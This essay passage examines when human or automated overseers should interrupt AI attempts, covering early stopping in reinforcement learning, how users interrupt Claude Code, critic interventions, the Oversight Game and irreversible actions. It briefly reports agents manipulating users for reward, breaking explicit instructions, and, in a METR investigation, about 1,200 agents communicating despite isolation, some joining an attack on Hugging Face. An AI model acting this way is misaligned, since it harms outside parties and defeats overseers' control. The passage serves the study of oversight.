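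The model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition in which the best human score was 90. It used a great deal of computing, starting from 64 proofs for each problem and revising them for up to 16 rounds. The result shows that a supervisor can wait until the end and still judge the reasoning as well as the answer. Shao and colleagues did not train the same model with marks for each step, so the score is not evidence that waiting for a complete proof is better.

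### Cutting failing attempts short

Letting every attempt finish takes a lot of computation, especially when the attempt fails. According to earlier research that Yang and colleagues cite, failed attempts average 10,000 to 15,000 more tokens (words or parts of words) than successful ones. Engineers have therefore started looking for ways to stop failing attempts early.

Whether to stop an attempt depends on what else the computing could achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new attempt uses 15,000 tokens and succeeds 20 per cent of the time, while finishing the current one would take 10,000 more. A million tokens would produce about 13 successes if used on new attempts, but only five if used to finish attempts with a 5 per cent chance of recovery. In this example, continuing is worthwhile if the chance of recovery is above about 13 per cent. This is a version of the rule for when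 to wait, but it weighs computing use instead of harm.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, estimate that chance while the model is writing. A second program predicts the reward the attempt will eventually earn. The software also keeps a running average of how far the model's choices of words have strayed from those it rated most likely. It stops the attempt when

*z > β × max(V, ε)*

Here *z* is the running average, *V* is the predicted reward, and *ε* is a small minimum value. The software adjusts *β* to control how often it stops attempts. A promising attempt can therefore stray further before the software stops it. A stopped attempt counts as a failure, so the penalty applies close to where the attempt started to go wrong.

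In a test on three sets of maths problems, a model trained on attempts stopped at carefully chosen points averaged 73.2 per cent, compared with 71.2 per cent for the same model trained on complete attempts. It also used 22 per cent fewer tokens during training. On AIME 2024, the score was 45.3 per cent when every attempt could finish, 46.3 per cent with careful stopping, and 42.4 per cent with stopping at random points. The improvements are small, but the comparison shows that stopping attempts at the wrong time is worse than letting them finish.

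Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method will sometimes stop an attempt that would have recovered. Stopping the model after "74 − 30 = 44" would have recorded a failure and given the model no chance to practise checking. According to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), early stopping suits mathematical reasoning because an early wrong step makes success unlikely. That becomes less true as a model gets better at correcting itself, so a stopping rule that works early in training may later cut off the most instructive attempts.

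Engineers have several ways to limit this risk. Li and colleagues cut no attempts short until the program that predicts rewards has become reliable. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a system that lets every attempt in the first batch at each new task finish, and can require some attempts in later batches to run to the end however unpromising they look. Engineers can also start with a low limit on length and raise it as the model improves. The survey reports that the DeepScaleR project used about 3,800 hours of chip time this way, compared with an estimated 70,000 if it had allowed full-length attempts throughout.

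In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), programs that write software train only on unfinished attempts. The system scores each one against criteria drawn from older attempts with known results. Those older attempts therefore had to finish before the system could assess how a new one was likely to end.

### When the attempt itself can do damage

In all these methods, letting a mistake play out wastes computing time at most, because a wrong proof in training harms no one. Mistakes can do harm when a model works as an agent, taking actions on real computer systems. An agent asked to fix a fault in a shop's website might delete customer records in its third step and still deliver code that passes every test. Outcome feedback would reward the whole attempt, and even a perfect check of the result would come too late to save the records.

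An agent can also earn a good result by influencing whoever judges it. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is rewarded for its users' reported satisfaction and might steer those users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Judging each action on its own merits removes that incentive. They recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and step feedback otherwise. For an agent on a live system, a complete measure would have to include any damage done along the way. If nobody can undo an action, the overseer has to judge it before it takes effect, as human supervisors of AI coding agents sometimes do.

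## When people interrupt AI coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, change code and run commands. A developer might ask one to repair the checkout page of an online shop, then watch while it edits the page and runs the tests. If the agent starts changing the wrong file, the developer can interrupt at once or wait to see whether it corrects the mistake.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervised Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asked for permission before each action. Users who turned on full automatic approval could still interrupt it at any time.

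Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, users did so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5 per cent of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a message and stopping.

The interruption rate is a share of turns, so it makes interruptions look rarer than they are. Among the 20,574 real coding sessions that Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, the median Claude Code session had five messages from the user. If each turn had a 9 per cent chance of an interruption, about 38 per cent of five-turn sessions would contain at least one, compared with 23 per cent at the beginners' rate.

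### Why delegation and interruption rise together

Users who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, so they have little need to interrupt. With automatic approval, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent partway. Anthropic therefore thinks that experienced users have changed how they supervise rather than stopped supervising.

The change in settings could even account for the whole rise. Suppose users always interrupt 1 per cent of turns when they approve each action and 21 per cent when they don't, and that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. Users would then interrupt 5 per cent of turns overall if 20 per cent of sessions used automatic approval (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21), and 9 per cent if 40 per cent did. These rates are invented, but they show that the published averages could come from users who never got better at spotting mistakes.

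Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may have better instincts about when to step in, or may give the agent harder tasks. People who found the agent frustrating may have quit well before their 750th session, so experienced users may differ from beginners in more than practice.

People interrupt agents less as the agents improve. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

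### Waiting for the agent to ask or finish

The agent can also stop by itself. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35 per cent of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

An independent study, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), found a different pattern in sessions that open-source developers had agreed to publish. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. These developers may not be typical, and the two teams may have counted questions differently, so it is unclear how often Claude Code asks in general.

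Users were about ten times as likely to let the agent finish and then object as to interrupt it. After about 46 per cent of prompts, they corrected the result, rejected it or reported that it didn't work. Users usually lose little by waiting until the end of a turn, since the median turn in these logs lasted about 20 seconds. But one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more, long enough for an early mistake to affect a lot of later work.

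### Whether the interruptions were well timed

A count of interruptions, like a count of a test car's disengagements, doesn't show which ones were necessary or well timed, and it leaves out any mistakes the user missed. Many interruptions also have little to do with mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, users were supplying missing technical information or corrections in 32 per cent of cases. In 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had enough help to continue alone.

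To judge whether an interruption was well timed, researchers need to know what the agent would have done without it. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied recordings of agents browsing websites and doing office work without help. The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors, typically within two or three steps. If coding agents are similar, a developer who interrupts at every error will often interrupt an agent that would have recovered by itself. When the error does no harm, it would make sense to wait a few steps and intervene only if the agent hasn't recovered, although the slowest recovery took 78 steps.

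Stepping in can also make things worse. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, ran agents on the same tasks with and without an automatic critic. When the critic predicted failure, it either undid the agent's last action or gave the agent a warning. The change in the success rate is

*f × r − (1 − f) × d*

Here *f* is the share of tasks the agent fails when left alone, *r* is the share of those failures the critic rescues, and *d* is the share of successes the critic ruins.

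In a trial on simulated household tasks, one agent failed about 89 per cent of the time alone. A critic's interventions turned 12 per cent of those failures into successes and 56 per cent of the successes into failures, for a net gain of about 4.5 percentage points in the success rate. If the agent had failed only half the time alone, the same critic would have lowered its success rate by 22 points. On question-answering tasks, where the agents did much better alone, the critic never raised the success rate. It lowered one agent's rate by about 26 points, even though it was good at predicting failure.

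The critic's warning conveyed only that failure was likely, whereas a developer can explain what is wrong. That should rescue more attempts and ruin fewer. But a developer who steps in at every warning sign will still sometimes ruin an attempt that would have succeeded.

Engineers could test the timing of an interruption directly by copying the project at that moment and letting the agent continue on the copy, much as Waymo simulates what a car would have done if its safety driver had not taken over. The studies of Claude Code users did not do this, so they can't show how many interruptions were necessary.

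### Who learns from an interruption

A coding agent may not remember a mistake in its next session the way a student pilot would on the next flight. Training changes a model's *weights*, the numbers that hold what it has learned, but companies usually leave the weights fixed while people use the model. If a developer interrupts to explain that the shop's prices already include tax, the agent can use that lesson in later sessions only if something stores it.

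| Where the lesson goes | How long it lasts | What it can improve |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Until the session ends, or the software drops or shortens its older parts | The current task |
| A saved instruction or memory file | Until somebody changes it | Later sessions that load it |
| Later training | As long as new models retain it | Potentially every user's sessions |

Some evidence suggests that agents carry lessons over within a session. In Duan and colleagues' recordings, after an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76 per cent of later errors of the same type in that attempt, but only 48 per cent of errors of other types. The earlier correction was still in the agent's record of the attempt and may have helped. But the types of error an agent has already fixed may just be easier to fix, so learning may explain only part of the gap.

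Agents don't always follow stored instructions. Tang and colleagues found that the most common problem, in 38 per cent of cases, was an agent breaking an explicit instruction, sometimes after the developer had objected repeatedly. Problems also tended to persist from one session to the next in the same project. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) points out that research often assumes an agent starts, does one task and exits, and argues for agents with memory that lasts across sessions.

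Some saved settings don't teach the agent anything about the work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Such a rule saves the user from having to approve the same command again, but the agent is just as likely to make a mistake.

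The lesson from an interruption could spread furthest through later training, but the developer who interrupts has little control over that. The company that trains the model needs permission to use the session, and then has to pick out the correction and turn it into a training example.

The developer, meanwhile, learns which tasks the agent gets wrong and what to specify next time. So in the rule for when to wait, *L* is often mostly the value of what the developer learns. Watching the agent mishandle tax may teach a developer something the first time, but a developer who has already seen it five times gains almost nothing and would do better to interrupt and write the instruction down.

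Knowledgeable users seem to get more from an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. This finding doesn't show that they gained their knowledge by supervising agents.

### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies how an agent and a human could both learn when the human should get involved. At each step, an existing program proposes an action. The agent decides whether to take that action or ask the human, and at the same time the human decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it.

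| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent acts** | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | The action goes ahead | The human can allow it, replace it or shut the agent down |

Overman and Bayati wanted to model situations in which forcing an agent to stop is impractical or impossible, so the human in their model can't stop an agent that doesn't ask. Claude Code's users, however, can interrupt at any time.

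They prove that in any situation where acting serves the agent at least as well as asking, it also serves the human at least as well. The proof assumes that the game is a *potential game*, in which each player's expected total reward is the sum of a shared part and a private part that the player can't change. So if the agent gains by acting instead of asking, the shared part must have risen. The human also receives the shared part, so the human could lose only if their private part fell. The proof rules this out by also assuming that the human gets no private benefit from being asked.

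The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human exactly the same reward. The guarantee is then true almost by definition, and the hard part is building an agent whose reward matches what the human wants. A weaker result allows some mismatch. If the two players' expected rewards never differ by more than *δ*, the human gains whenever the agent gains more than 2*δ* by acting.

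The assumption about private benefits may also fail when the human is learning. If each question helps a developer understand the project better, the developer benefits from being asked. Unless the designer adds that benefit to the shared reward, the agent may ask too rarely.

In the main experiment, the shared reward included penalties for causing harm, for asking and for overseeing. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to unlock the front door for party guests invited by email, but doesn't say which emails count as invitations. If the agent guesses, it has an 80 per cent chance of making a mistake with a 40-point penalty, so the expected loss is 32 points. Asking and overseeing each carry a 3-point penalty, so it is better to do both and lose 6 points than to let the agent guess. When the agent is only searching for the email, nothing can go wrong, so asking and overseeing would lose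 6 points for no benefit.

A coding agent's questions can disrupt a developer's work. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* cites research that found developers need 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes while working on security or the overall design of a system.

Overman and Bayati trained two versions of a language model, one as the agent and one as the "human", on 114 scenarios and tested them on 30 others. These are the averages over ten runs:

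| | Agent asked | "Human" oversaw |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps | 3.9% | 2.7% |

At risky steps, neither rate fell below about 98 per cent in any run. At safe steps the results varied more, and in one run the agent asked 19 per cent of the time. The paper describes these ten runs as "successful", so others may have failed.

Training contributed less to the high rates at risky steps than the table suggests. The models already had instructions to ask or oversee when a task was risky or ambiguous, and early in training both did so at about 85 per cent of risky steps. They also did so at 40 to 50 per cent of safe steps, so learning when not to ask or oversee was much of what they gained from training.

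The scenarios also made the danger easy to recognise. When the agent had to decide how long the guests' access should last, the description included the fact that the user had given no end time. A developer watching commands scroll past has no such description. The experiment therefore shows that two models can learn to coordinate when the risks are clearly described, but not that a tired person would oversee at the right moments.

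### What software can undo

Developers can often wait before interrupting a coding agent because they can undo many software mistakes. *Version control* keeps earlier versions of the code, so a developer can discard a bad change in seconds. A *test environment* is a separate copy of a system, where an agent can break an online shop's checkout without losing a real order. In a *staged release*, developers give a new version to a few customers before the rest. If the new version would overcharge all 100,000 customers, releasing it to 1 per cent of them first limits the damage to 1,000 customers, provided somebody notices the fault before the next stage.

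These methods keep *H*, the harm from a mistake, low. Tang and colleagues classed 90.5 per cent of the problems they found as wasting effort and reducing trust rather than causing irreversible damage. The figure is rough because the program that rated severity agreed with experts in only 64 per cent of a sample. It also covers only problems that developers noticed and complained about.

Each protection has gaps. Version control can't restore work that nobody had saved to it. A developer can restore deleted customer records only if there is a recent backup. They can apologise for an email sent to the wrong customer, but the customer has still read it, and a mistaken payment may be hard to recover. An agent can delete data, send an email or make a payment in under a second, so an overseer has to judge these actions beforehand.

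Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. A person who approves every action would therefore see about 124 reversible actions for each irreversible one, which makes it hard to stay attentive. Anthropic later reported that users approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans it showed them.

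It makes sense to save the human's attention for plans and actions that are hard to undo. Developers seem to want this. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65 per cent wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code.

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans. The check blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems, and allows the rest. The usage figures from early 2026 therefore describe a form of supervision that is no longer the default on those plans.

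Anthropic compared the check with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real developers. The check still missed 116 of the commands, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

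Developers can also run an agent in a *sandbox*, which limits what its tools can reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as safe but laborious, because developers have to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs to do.

Letting mistakes run in an isolated test is safe only if the isolation works. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills in an evaluation that should have kept them fully isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. An overseer who let the agents' mistakes run because it was only a test would have badly underestimated *H*.
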